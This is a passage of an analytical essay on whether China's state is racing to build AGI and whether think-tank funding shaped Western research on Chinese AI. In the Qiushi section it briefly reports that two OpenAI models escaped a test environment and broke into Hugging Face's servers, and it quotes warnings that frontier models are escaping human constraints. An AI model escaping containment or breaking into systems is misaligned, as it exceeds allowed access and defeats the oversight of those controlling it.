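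For the top leadership, though, Jamestown mostly reads AGI into statements that don't mention it. It says Xi's 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions" although he didn't use the term. It reads his 2025 call to win the advantage in AI as a tacit endorsement because it came after DeepSeek's success. The AI+ drafters wrote about agents and large models, which Jamestown calls "applied AGI". It also treats a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty as a sign of what the Party-state thinks, though he runs a private company. Jamestown also contradicts itself by quoting the 2017 plan's use of 通用人工智能 and then saying that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of naming AGI.

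The two-pillar theory is also hard to disprove. If spending on applications counts as pursuing AGI, almost any Chinese AI policy confirms the theory. Supporting it would require evidence that more money or chips are going to frontier models than a government would spend if it only wanted good software for its factories.

### What the term means

Hannas and Chang take 通用人工智能 to mean AGI, while sceptics think officials may only mean general-purpose AI. The sceptics can point to the industry ministry's meeting in June 2025, where officials used 通用 to mean "general-purpose" when they mentioned general large models alongside models built for a single industry.

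Most of the dispute is about one meeting. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, used the term for the first time and stressed the need to develop the technology. In ChinaTalk's imagined debate of early 2025, *Is China racing to develop AGI?*, a character called the Believer argues that the leaders must at least have discussed human-level AI, because everyone was talking about AGI that spring. The Skeptic replies that Party newspapers often explain a new policy phrase after a big meeting. A couple of months after this one, the *People's Daily* ran an article that cited the meeting, distinguished specialised AI from AI that can do many tasks, and said the second kind was at an early stage. The Skeptic adds that the industry ministry then made the term a focus of a funding round, alongside humanoid robots and the Metaverse. The projects aimed at data centres with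 1,024 AI chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

The funding round is the more useful of the Skeptic's two points, because a newspaper article can play down an ambition. A thousand chips are too few to reach human-level AI by the American method, so the ministry either meant something more modest or did not know what AGI would cost.

Usage has probably shifted since. In *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, a January *People's Daily* conversation about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, Peng and Zeng (2026) contrasted people's enthusiasm for 通用人工智能 with how they talk about superintelligence. That places the term one step below superintelligence, where an English speaker would put AGI. The English introduction, in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), uses "artificial general intelligence".

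But even a Chinese speaker who definitely means AGI may mean something less radical by it than Sam Altman does. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes a Shanghai bar called the AGI Bar, where the joke is that it's "all about bubbles". ByteDance and Z.ai sent congratulatory flowers when it opened. Qian argues that AGI is a business buzzword in this setting.

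The translation therefore matters less than those arguing about it suggest. If the Politburo meant general-purpose AI, Jamestown loses its best evidence linking the top leadership to AGI. If it meant AGI, the leaders wanted in 2023 to develop machines that could do human work, which is a weaker aim than racing to dominate the world with them.

### What the companies want

Some Chinese founders and executives have said openly that they want to build AGI or superintelligence. The Believer in ChinaTalk's debate quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek saying "Our destination is AGI." Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said his company was doing research "around superintelligence and superalignment" (the problem of controlling AI cleverer than people) and aimed to lead the world. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave the most commercial reason in early 2025. He expected AGI to do more than 80 per cent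 of what people can do, and argued that because wages make up about half of the world's output, whoever achieved it would create the world's largest industry. By September he was calling superintelligence the ultimate goal.

In November 2026 jacquesthibs reported that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". His impression was that Chinese companies were now convinced about AGI but not yet about superintelligence. Wu and Tang look like exceptions, at least publicly. Robin Li of Baidu has said that the best AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there.

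The Believer thinks the state has adopted the founders' goal, noting that Liang met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of DeepSeek's breakthrough. The Skeptic replies that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. The government work report that Liang had supposedly discussed with Li promoted AI+, wide use of large models, and AI-enabled phones, so if Liang asked for help with AGI, he didn't get it.

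ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* reports that Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted a summit called AGI-Next in Beijing in January 2026. Tang shared the stage there with leading researchers from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports that Tang asked the government for a better business environment, less pressure on start-ups and fairer competition between large and small firms, which suggests that he expects to do the work himself.

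The gap between companies and the state has narrowed since ChinaTalk staged its debate. By the summer of 2026, according to the Asia Society, DeepSeek was partly state-owned and had no conventional business model, and its valuation depended on the expectation that the state would support it. The Chinese state thus owns part of a company whose stated purpose is AGI, which the Skeptic would find harder to explain than anything the Believer raised in 2025. The shareholding doesn't prove that officials share that purpose, since governments also buy into national champions for prestige or control, and DeepSeek still plans to publish its models.

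### Money and chips

A government that was racing would have to spend money on it, and much of the two characters' debate is about funding. The Believer's best example is the Bank of China's promise of a trillion yuan (about $140 billion), made in January 2025 at an event attended by several ministries. The Skeptic points out that the promise covers five years, which makes it $28 billion a year. Stargate, the data-centre project led by OpenAI, was meant to spend $100 billion a year. The bank's money was for AI models but also for robots, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-flying aircraft, and state banks dislike risky investments. However, the bank's chairman named computing centres in China's eight data-centre hubs as a priority, which supports the Believer.

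Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan over three years, more than it had invested in the previous ten. But that comes to about $17.5 billion a year, compared with the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024.

The Believer says China would build giant clusters if American export controls hadn't deprived it of chips. The Skeptic replies that, by one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they went into small data centres across the country, and many of them sat underused. The Skeptic concludes that China lacked belief in AGI rather than chips.

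Scattered chips are good evidence that China wasn't running an effective race in 2025, but weaker evidence about what its leaders wanted. The chips may be scattered partly because the state has been bad at bringing them together. *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by Sinolytics, a consultancy that advises companies on China, agrees that Beijing had not made AGI an official national goal. But it also describes an ambitious national plan to connect data centres across regions, which was going badly because of mismatched power supplies, incompatible technology and institutional inefficiency.

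ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had won the debate, particularly on government policy, and the evidence in early 2025 supported that judgment. It said it would change its view if the government or big investors radically centralised resources while changing their public tone. Two events in the autumn of 2026 are relevant to that test.

### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The commerce ministry's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. Since the day it came out, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. This requirement also covers deals that were already under way.

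Rong Zhihui (2026), in the magazine *Nanfengchuang*, describes the draft's technical thresholds. A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable. The requirement would also cover agents that could, for example, reliably break a job into 20 or more steps or coordinate 60 copies at once. An outright ban would apply to models trained on what Chinese law calls core data, the most sensitive category, and to high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

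China's revised export controls can be read as evidence of an AI race or of concern for safety. Beijing has started to define frontier AI by scale and world ranking, and to stop it from leaving the country, which fits the idea of a race. But the banned list also includes AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the aim was to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026). In the fuller interview, CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the spokesperson spoke of guarding against loss of control and improper spread.

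The exemptions fit neither reading well. The draft doesn't cover anything that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, and companies that export by open-sourcing would get near-automatic licences. Foreigners could also go on using restricted Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces. According to Rong, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 can't use the exemption because it is closed and over the parameter limit, while the rules would barely affect DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which is in the world's top ten, because anyone can download it. A government that feared losing control of AI ought to worry more about V4-Pro, because nobody can recall it, and one guarding a secret path to AGI wouldn't let its leading laboratories publish their work.

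A better explanation is that Beijing doesn't want foreigners to buy its AI companies. Manus, a Chinese start-up that made a popular agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta announced it would buy the company for more than $2 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026. New rules on outbound investment came into force in July, and Manus abandoned the deal in August. Rong sees the draft catalogue as the next step. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade professor, said the catalogue could stop others from "cherry-picking" China's best technology. The other 17 technologies in the draft, which include solar-cell manufacturing and gene therapy, also fit this explanation.

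### Qiushi on losing control

The second event was an essay published on 16 November in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. Qing (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, wrote that "frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints". During an "intelligence explosion", Qing wrote, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and there might even be risks to human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发, the phrase translated here as "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a burst of intelligence. That reading changes little, because the essay still warns about unexpected goals and human survival.

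Official writers had been moving unsteadily towards this for some months. A year earlier China's internet regulator had updated its AI safety framework, and the Jamestown Foundation's account of it highlighted the threats of disinformation, social instability and the loss of "discourse power" online. Then in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website, retold the incident and cited both Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of losing control completely and Yann LeCun's dismissal of such fears. Zhong sided with those who think the risk is real, blamed America's preference for letting markets lead, and said that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer. But in September Beijing dismissed a wave of American warnings about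 human extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

In July the warnings were attributed to named foreign scientists. In November Qing made them without attribution in the printed journal. The editors evidently stood by this, because Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version published on the website eleven days later, repeats the passage word for word.

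Qing's mention of human survival still takes up only a couple of sentences in a long essay about international governance. Qing uses it to argue that no country can manage AI alone, then criticises unnamed countries for repeated export controls and exclusive clubs, and promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization that China has set up in Shanghai. Anyone trying to recruit developing countries to a Chinese-led organisation would have reason to make the danger sound global. Qing also does not propose that anyone slow AI development.

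The Believer argued in 2025 that nobody worries about extinction from a technology they think is impossible. Qing's warning is better evidence that the Party takes AGI seriously than anything available then. But believing that an intelligence explosion could happen doesn't mean wanting to cause one first. Some Americans who came to believe in it want to race, and others want a treaty. If Chinese leaders come to share the belief, they could choose either, and the reassuring argument that China won't race because its leaders don't believe in AGI will no longer hold.

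### Signs that would separate the readings

Some events that people cite as proof of a race, such as travel limits and blocked takeovers, would also happen in a country that only wanted a strong AI industry. Others would be hard to explain without a state AGI programme. The table gives the public record as of early December 2026.

| Sign | How well it separates the readings | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|---|
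| The state pools chips into a few giant clusters | Well. Spreading AI through an economy doesn't require it | No public sign |
| A large budget line for AGI | Well, if the sum is enough for frontier training | No. The known programmes are small or cover many technologies |
| An order to stop publishing leading models and research | Well | No. The draft controls exempt open-source work |
| A Party or state plan with a date for human-level AI | Fairly well, though plans can be wishful | Not in the AI+ targets or the five-year plan's passage on AI+ |
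| State ownership of laboratories | Partly. Governments also buy national champions | Yes, in part, at DeepSeek |
| Controls on selling AI technology abroad | Poorly. They also protect industry | Yes. Registration is in force and the full list is in draft |
| Travel limits on researchers | Poorly. They also protect trade secrets | Reportedly, in 2025 |
| Limits on what laboratories may train at home | Well, as a sign of concern about losing control | Not in the draft controls, which cover exports |

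The order to stop publishing may be the easiest of these to spot from abroad, because foreign programmers would notice the missing models within weeks. One company closing its models would mean little, because companies have commercial reasons to do so and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is already closed. A rule covering Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba together would be much more significant. Xi committed to open source in his July speech, but ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* asked that same month whether the commitment would last. It discussed three futures for Chinese AI, including full nationalisation.

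## Whether funding shaped the findings

Analysts who read the same Chinese documents often disagree about what Beijing wants, and critics tend to attribute the disagreement to who funds them. The most common criticism is that research on Chinese AI finds a security threat because it is "security-funded". That term conflates what an organisation studies with where its money comes from.

CSET studies security, and its founding director and William Hannas both came from the intelligence agencies, but nearly all its money has come from Open Philanthropy, whose main interest in AI is the risk of catastrophe. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a grant record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gives the first award as $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy then added $8 million, which it filed under "potential risks from advanced artificial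 intelligence", and another $42 million in 2021. CSET said this took its total funding for 2019 to 2025 past $100 million, and named its other supporters as the Hewlett Foundation, a network of universities interested in public-interest technology, and Georgetown. CSET is therefore not "security-funded" in the way RAND is, if the term means that defence or intelligence bodies, arms companies or donors with a national-security purpose pay for the work.

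A foundation can bias research as easily as an arms company can. An arms company sells more weapons when China looks more dangerous, but it is harder to say which way Open Philanthropy would have wanted CSET's findings to lean. People who fear that AI will escape human control usually want developers to slow down, and a strong China makes that harder to argue for. But they also want governments to take AGI seriously, and governments pay more attention to a technology when a rival is pursuing it.

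### CSET staff in the White House

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes the most detailed charge against CSET, drawing on records the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Jason Matheny left CSET for the White House in March 2021. There he hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

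Buchanan later helped design the chip export controls. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. Senator Ted Cruz had named Moskovitz in 2024 letters complaining that AI companies were shaping policy from inside the government.

The payroll arrangement sounds worse than it was, because the government reimbursed Georgetown. Taxpayers, rather than Open Philanthropy, therefore paid for Buchanan's time at the White House. Buchanan told the *Examiner* that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The *Examiner* concedes that ties to CSET don't prove that its donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often back people who already agree with them.

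The paper puts Open Philanthropy's support for CSET at $97 million between 2019 and 2021. That figure combines the $55 million and $42 million grants but omits the $8 million one, which would bring the total to $105 million. CSET also had to make the money last until 2025. Neither correction changes the main point, that CSET depended on a single donor.

The timing is stronger evidence against a profit motive. Open Philanthropy launched CSET two years before Anthropic's first funding round, so Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic can't explain why the centre exists. The stake could still have given him a financial interest in what CSET's former staff did in 2022. In 2025 he moved it, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

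### The Horizon fellowships

Open Philanthropy has also helped to staff Congress. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), it "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows. Horizon is a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in government and think tanks. In 2023 it had a fellow with each of the three senators closest to the majority leader on AI legislation, although one of these fellows worked mainly on biosecurity. Others were at the Pentagon, the State Department, RAND and CSET.

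Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, called this a conflict of interest because the fellows might help write laws that benefited OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had ties to the foundation. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated one of the foundation's grants to CSET, sat on Anthropic's board.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme had no particular policy goals, didn't direct fellows to specific congressional offices and didn't screen applicants for a belief in long-term AI risk. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He added that it funded many people who didn't share its fears of catastrophe, that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated any of them.

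Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though the foundation also said it valued ideological diversity. Levine wouldn't say how much the foundation had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot didn't answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's budget still came from it. Those two numbers would best show how independent Horizon had become.

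The investigation is good evidence that one foundation influenced who advised Congress on AI, but much weaker evidence about China. The critics in the article worried that the fellows would draw senators' attention to extinction and away from bias, misinformation and copyright. That could be true even if nobody had exaggerated Chinese AI. The critics also thought Open Philanthropy's allies would help the leading companies by pushing for licences to build advanced AI, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing that June.

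### Eric Schmidt's investments

Eric Schmidt is a better example for the critics, because for three years he had strong opinions about China and a large portfolio of technology investments while holding public office. While the NSCAI he chaired was asking for more military spending on AI, he had money in Rebellion Defense, a start-up that builds AI for defence and security agencies. In a form that the U.S. House of Representatives (2023) published before a hearing, he listed Rebellion among the companies he served as a director, officer or adviser.

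*Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*, a 2022 report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, traced what Schmidt built around the commission. The group counted at least 24 people whom the Federation of American Scientists had placed in federal agencies through a programme that Schmidt helped to fund. At least 13 of the commission's staff followed its executive director to Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. Politico had earlier reported that Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic company, paid the salaries of two people in the White House science office. The office's former general counsel later filed a whistleblower complaint about conflicts of interest there.

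Schmidt Futures said it was only one of 20 contributors to the fellowship programme. The researchers thought it was the main contributor but couldn't check, because Schmidt Futures is a for-profit company and doesn't have to publish its grants. They also counted every fellow as part of Schmidt's influence, although at least six worked on clean energy. The commission had been secretive too. Throughout its first year it failed to act on requests for its records, and the privacy group EPIC sued it.

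The same watchdog found that Schmidt had money in Chinese AI. In 2019, while he was warning that China was using AI for an "autocratic agenda", his foundation put $17 million into an investment fund, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*. Campaign for Accountability, the watchdog's parent organisation, explained in *Tech Transparency Project Uncovers New Ties Between Eric Schmidt and Chinese AI* (2024) that the fund feeds into Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group that owns shares in many AI companies. It added that emails suggest Schmidt may have improperly used the commission's staff to identify people in China's AI industry.

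This complicates the claim that Schmidt talked up China to sell software to the Pentagon. The commission wanted tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, which would hurt the kind of company that Hillhouse owns. The investment is even some evidence that he meant what he said, since a person who expects Chinese AI to do well has a reason both to warn Washington and to buy shares. It was also less than 0.1% of his fortune, which the watchdog put at $21 billion. He still had a conflict of interest, because he was advising the government about an industry in which he stood to gain from both American alarm and Chinese success. The public learned about his stake in Chinese success years later.

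### What the donor lists show

Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* has the most complete funding figures for American think tanks, covering 50 of them from 2019 to 2023. The institute opposes what it calls a militarised foreign policy, and it chose to count the donors it suspects of promoting one, namely arms companies, foreign governments and the US government. Its totals are minimums, because many think tanks publish only ranges and the researchers added up the low ends. The institute's 2026 update, *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, adds figures for 2024.

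The table combines these with the organisations' own disclosures. It includes the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a government-owned think tank whose accounts for 2023–24, in ASPI (2025), list every payment and its purpose. The sums cover different years, so they are more useful for comparing the organisations' types of funding than the amounts.

| Think tank | Arms companies | Governments | Open Philanthropy |
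|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | None among the funders it named in 2021 | None among the funders it named in 2021 | $105 million in three grants by 2021 |
| CNAS | At least $6.6 million in 2019–23 and $1.42 million in 2024 | $250,000 from the United Arab Emirates for a report in 2016 | Several grants, including one in 2020 for Paul Scharre |
| RAND | Refuses money from companies that mainly supply the Pentagon | More than $1.4 billion from the US government in 2019–23 | $15.5 million in spring 2023 and $2.5 million in May 2025, among other gifts |
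| CSIS | At least $4.1 million in 2019–23 | At least $250,000 each from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in 2024–25 | Between $5,000 and $49,999 in 2024–25 |
| ASPI | A$443,000 in 2023–24 | A$5.3 million from Australia's Defence Department and A$1.4 million from the US State Department in 2023–24 | None listed in 2023–24 |

Federal agencies supplied 92 per cent of RAND's American contract and grant revenue in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements*. Not all of this money is military. InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation* reproduces a 2022 breakdown in which the Air Force, the Army, the Defense Secretary's office and other national security agencies paid about 42 per cent of RAND's revenue, and the health department paid more than the Air Force did. Private contributions to RAND rose from $32.7 million in 2024 to $96.7 million in 2025.

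ASPI reports that core funding from the Australian Defence Department made up 32.8 per cent of its income, but its detailed accounts show that the department also paid for workshops, training and research listed under another heading. Including those payments raises the department's share to about 43 per cent. Arms companies gave only 3.6 per cent, and Microsoft alone gave nearly as much as all of them combined. The American State Department paid for projects on data, "persuasive technology" and the theft of intellectual property by hacking. A critic who wants to explain ASPI's views by its funding should therefore look at the two governments before the arms companies.

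CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, has a more mixed set of donors. Its *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* page lists Taiwan, Japan and South Korea in the top band, and all three have good reasons to want America to stay alert to China. Brookings takes smaller sums from similar sources. Its *Honor Roll 2025 Fiscal Year* (2026) includes Japan's air force and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The largest donors to the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, include some concerned with catastrophe and others with national security. Coefficient Giving and the Pentagon each gave it more than $1 million in 2025, according to its *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026).

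Eighteen of the 50 think tanks in Quincy's first survey named no donors. One was the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), whose fellow Michael Rosen suspected that Beijing was involved in American opposition to data centres. Readers can't check who funds AEI, though a moderator at one of its events thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support.

### Interests on the other side

People who think the threat is inflated have interests too. Jessica Kuntz, who criticized the China hawks in a 2024 article, was an associate partner at the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group. She wrote with some sympathy about technology companies that have Chinese customers or suppliers and are now caught up in economic nationalism, which are the sort of companies that hire consultants. Her article names her employer but not its clients, so readers can't tell from it whether any of them would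 gain if Washington became less alarmed about China. Alvin Graylin, who wrote the Asia Society's criticism of the AI race, had a long business career in China. Their backgrounds are a reason to check their arguments, but don't make those arguments wrong.

Chip companies have the clearest financial reason to oppose export controls, and they give to the same think tanks as arms companies do. CSIS's *Corporations* lists Qualcomm in the top band of donors, alongside Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, gave at least $100,000, and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association gave at least $50,000 each. A critic who assumes that Lockheed's money makes CSIS hawkish should, by the same reasoning, assume that Nvidia's makes it dovish. CSIS publishes the donors' names and bands but not what each donation paid for, so the list doesn't show whether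 any of the money supported research on export controls, or what that research found.

China does not appear among the governments that gave CSIS $5,000 or more in 2024–25. At least one well-known Western think tank, the Paris foreign-policy institute IFRI, listed the Chinese government as a funder, along with the American, French, Israeli and Russian governments and several arms companies. Quincy's tracker counts gifts from foreign governments and the companies they own or control, but not from private foreign companies or individuals, so it would miss a donation from a Chinese billionaire or a privately owned Chinese technology company.

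It also covers only American think tanks, which leaves out dialogue groups such as Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. The existing data on funding come mostly from people looking for hawkish money, and they have found a lot of it. Nobody has searched as thoroughly for similar interests behind engagement-minded work, so the data can't show that such work is free of them.

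Visitors to China also need to consider who pays the people they meet. In a sample of 45 leading think tanks worldwide, the five that were Chinese or Russian all had formal links to their governments or were part of them. A scholar at such an institute who gives a moderate answer may be sincere, but there are other answers the scholar isn't free to give.

### Four ways money can matter

Funding can affect which questions researchers ask, whom organisations hire, what researchers conclude and which findings get publicity. People who argue about think tank funding usually focus on the conclusions, but there is stronger evidence that it affects the choice of questions and hiring.

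RAND says on its website that its topics "are largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". When Open Philanthropy gave it $2.5 million in May 2025 to spend at Matheny's discretion, he put part of the money into a new centre for China studies, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). So a foundation that worries about catastrophe helped pay for more research on China at an organisation that works mostly for the government. By contrast, CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the centre's funding gave staff more freedom to find the most important problems, though only within the field that the grants had set.

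The choice of research questions can inflate a threat even if every answer is accurate. A hundred careful papers on Chinese AI and two on Chinese batteries would give Congress a distorted picture. Palmer (2025), in *An AI Manhattan Project?*, a column for *Foreign Policy*, argues that AI isn't the most important part of the technology contest with China, and that Washington pays too little attention to clean energy, where China is well ahead. He suggests that money is one reason: the Trump administration had cut federal research grants, AI donors were spending freely, and think tanks needed the income. He offers no figures and qualifies the suggestion with "perhaps".

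The investigators found most of their evidence in hiring. The Horizon fellows, Buchanan's move to the White House and the transfer of the NSCAI's staff to Schmidt's project all show donors helping to decide who would work on AI policy. Zwetsloot defended the fellowships by saying that Congress and the agencies lacked people who understood the technology and needed them to stand up to company lobbyists. That is a good argument for having the fellows, but it doesn't answer the worry that a donor who pays for them will end up with a government full of people who share the donor's concerns, even without giving them any instructions.

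Donors can also look for people who already agree with them. Paul Scharre of CNAS wrote the 2019 *Foreign Affairs* article against the arms-race narrative. Open Philanthropy's grant for his work came the following year, so it can't have caused the article, which may well have helped to attract the grant. A critic who saw only the grant and his later work would wrongly think the funding came before his views.

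The best figures on funding and publicity concern Ukraine rather than Chinese AI. Quincy found that when the American press covered US military involvement in Ukraine, it cited think tanks with arms-industry money seven times as often as those without. Size may explain some of that gap, because large think tanks have more experts for journalists to call and more donors of every kind. On Chinese AI, Alexandr Wang's false spending comparison spread widely without any think tank behind it, reaching Congress and *Time* almost four years after CSET published its much more careful estimate.

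Proof that a donor changed a conclusion is rare. In 2016 *The New York Times* reviewed documents from more than a dozen institutions and found that some had discussed reports' likely conclusions with donors before finishing the research (republished by WGBH, 2016). The same year CNAS took $250,000 for a private study of whether the United Arab Emirates should join an agreement that limited its access to armed drones. CNAS's chief executive sent the proposal to the Emirati ambassador and asked whether it was what he had in mind. After the study was finished, the ambassador told her it would "help push the debate in the right direction". Quincy Institute researchers, who describe this case, say such cases are uncommon. Neither example involves Chinese AI.

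### Different findings under one funder

CSET's work points in both directions, whereas it should lean one way if Open Philanthropy had been paying for a particular picture of China. CSET published Acharya and Arnold's low estimate of Chinese spending as well as Hannas and Chang's warnings about AGI. It also promoted Helen Toner's *Foreign Affairs* article on how far China lagged, and two years later she was running the centre. Playing down the threat evidently did not hurt her career there, and Hannas and Chang kept their jobs while warning about it.

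This rules out a funder or director who enforced a single view of how strong China was. Staff also probably did not censor themselves much on that subject, because each side could see the other publishing.

It rules out less than it seems to, however. Toner wrote about the quality of language models, and Hannas and Chang mostly about the state's aims and other routes to AGI, so all of them could be right. A foundation that feared AGI might also welcome both findings. Toner's article removed an argument against regulating AI, and Hannas and Chang's work gave officials another reason to take AGI seriously. Unlike Palmer, none of them concluded that AI was getting more attention than it deserved. A researcher who believed that would probably not have applied to CSET, so comparing those who did can't show what such a researcher would have written.

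Toner's and Hannas's careers may explain more than their shared funder. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board when the article came out, while Hannas came from the CIA. One would expect Toner to care about regulation and Hannas to think the government should read more Chinese-language material. But Open Philanthropy's money made it possible for both to work at CSET, so the question is again whether funding shaped the findings through hiring.

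Hannas changed his mind about whether the Chinese term for general AI means AGI, which is a cleaner test of whether funding shaped the findings. CSET had the same main funder throughout, so its funding can't easily explain the change. The release of ChatGPT in between is a more plausible explanation.

Findings varied at other think tanks too. Rosen's employer, AEI, also published the argument that Beijing puts adoption ahead of AGI, and a research institute that works for the Pentagon shared CSET's doubts about China's announced spending. If funders determined the findings, the Pentagon's researchers would have been the least likely to express those doubts.

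### The study nobody has done

Medical researchers have tested the effect of funding by comparing hundreds of studies. The National Academies' workshop report *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) describes a meta-analysis in which industry sponsorship or authors' conflicts of interest were associated with results and conclusions that favoured the sponsor. Such comparisons are possible in medicine because many teams test the same drug and report the same outcomes. They are harder to make for research on Chinese AI, where studies rarely address the same question.

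The closest equivalent for foreign policy concerns nuclear weapons. Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?*, looked at the funding of 45 leading think tanks and found that every one took money from companies that make nuclear weapons systems or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. They then interviewed nine current or former think-tank analysts and four people who manage grants. Direct censorship occurred but was rare. One analyst said a director had cancelled a project under pressure from its main funder. All but one or two of the nine admitted to censoring themselves. A grant manager at one ministry said recipients knew they might lose future funding if they were "very disloyal".

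Egeland and Pelopidas thought the most important effect of funding was "filtering," meaning that donors rarely change what an analyst writes but largely decide which analysts get paid to write. That matches the evidence on research about Chinese AI, where the best-documented effects of funding are on which questions get studied and who gets hired.

Their study can't show how much difference the money makes, because every think tank in the sample took it and there was no group without it for comparison. The 13 interviewees, not "dozens" as reported in Quincy's brief, weren't meant to be representative either. The problem may also be worse in nuclear policy than in AI. One interviewee said that all the funders in nuclear policy held broadly the same view. An analyst of Chinese AI, by contrast, can seek funding from the Pentagon, Nvidia or a foundation worried about extinction.

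Researchers could run a better test by asking readers to score several hundred papers on Chinese AI for how capable and how ambitious they made China look, without telling the readers who wrote or funded them. The researchers could then compare scores across funders and before and after large grants. The answer would still be incomplete, because they would have to leave out think tanks that name no donors, such as AEI.

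## Chinese competition as an argument against regulation

Since 2018, American companies and politicians have often cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI. Researchers who study Chinese AI don't control how other people use their work, regardless of who funds it, but they share the blame for any laws this argument has blocked if companies and politicians learned it from them. The quality of the research matters less than its critics suppose if companies and politicians would have made the argument anyway.

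The argument has three premises: regulation slows American companies down, China will not slow down, and a Chinese lead in AI would do more harm than regulation would prevent. The conclusion is that the United States should not regulate, or at least not yet. Senator Ted Cruz gave a short version in 2025, when he said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

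Abiri (2025), who teaches law at Peking University, sums up this reasoning in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* as "win first, tidy up later". Abiri adds that it depends on a premise people rarely state, that the lead America gains by not regulating will last. If China catches up within months, Americans will have accepted lasting risks for a brief advantage.

### How much rules slow companies down

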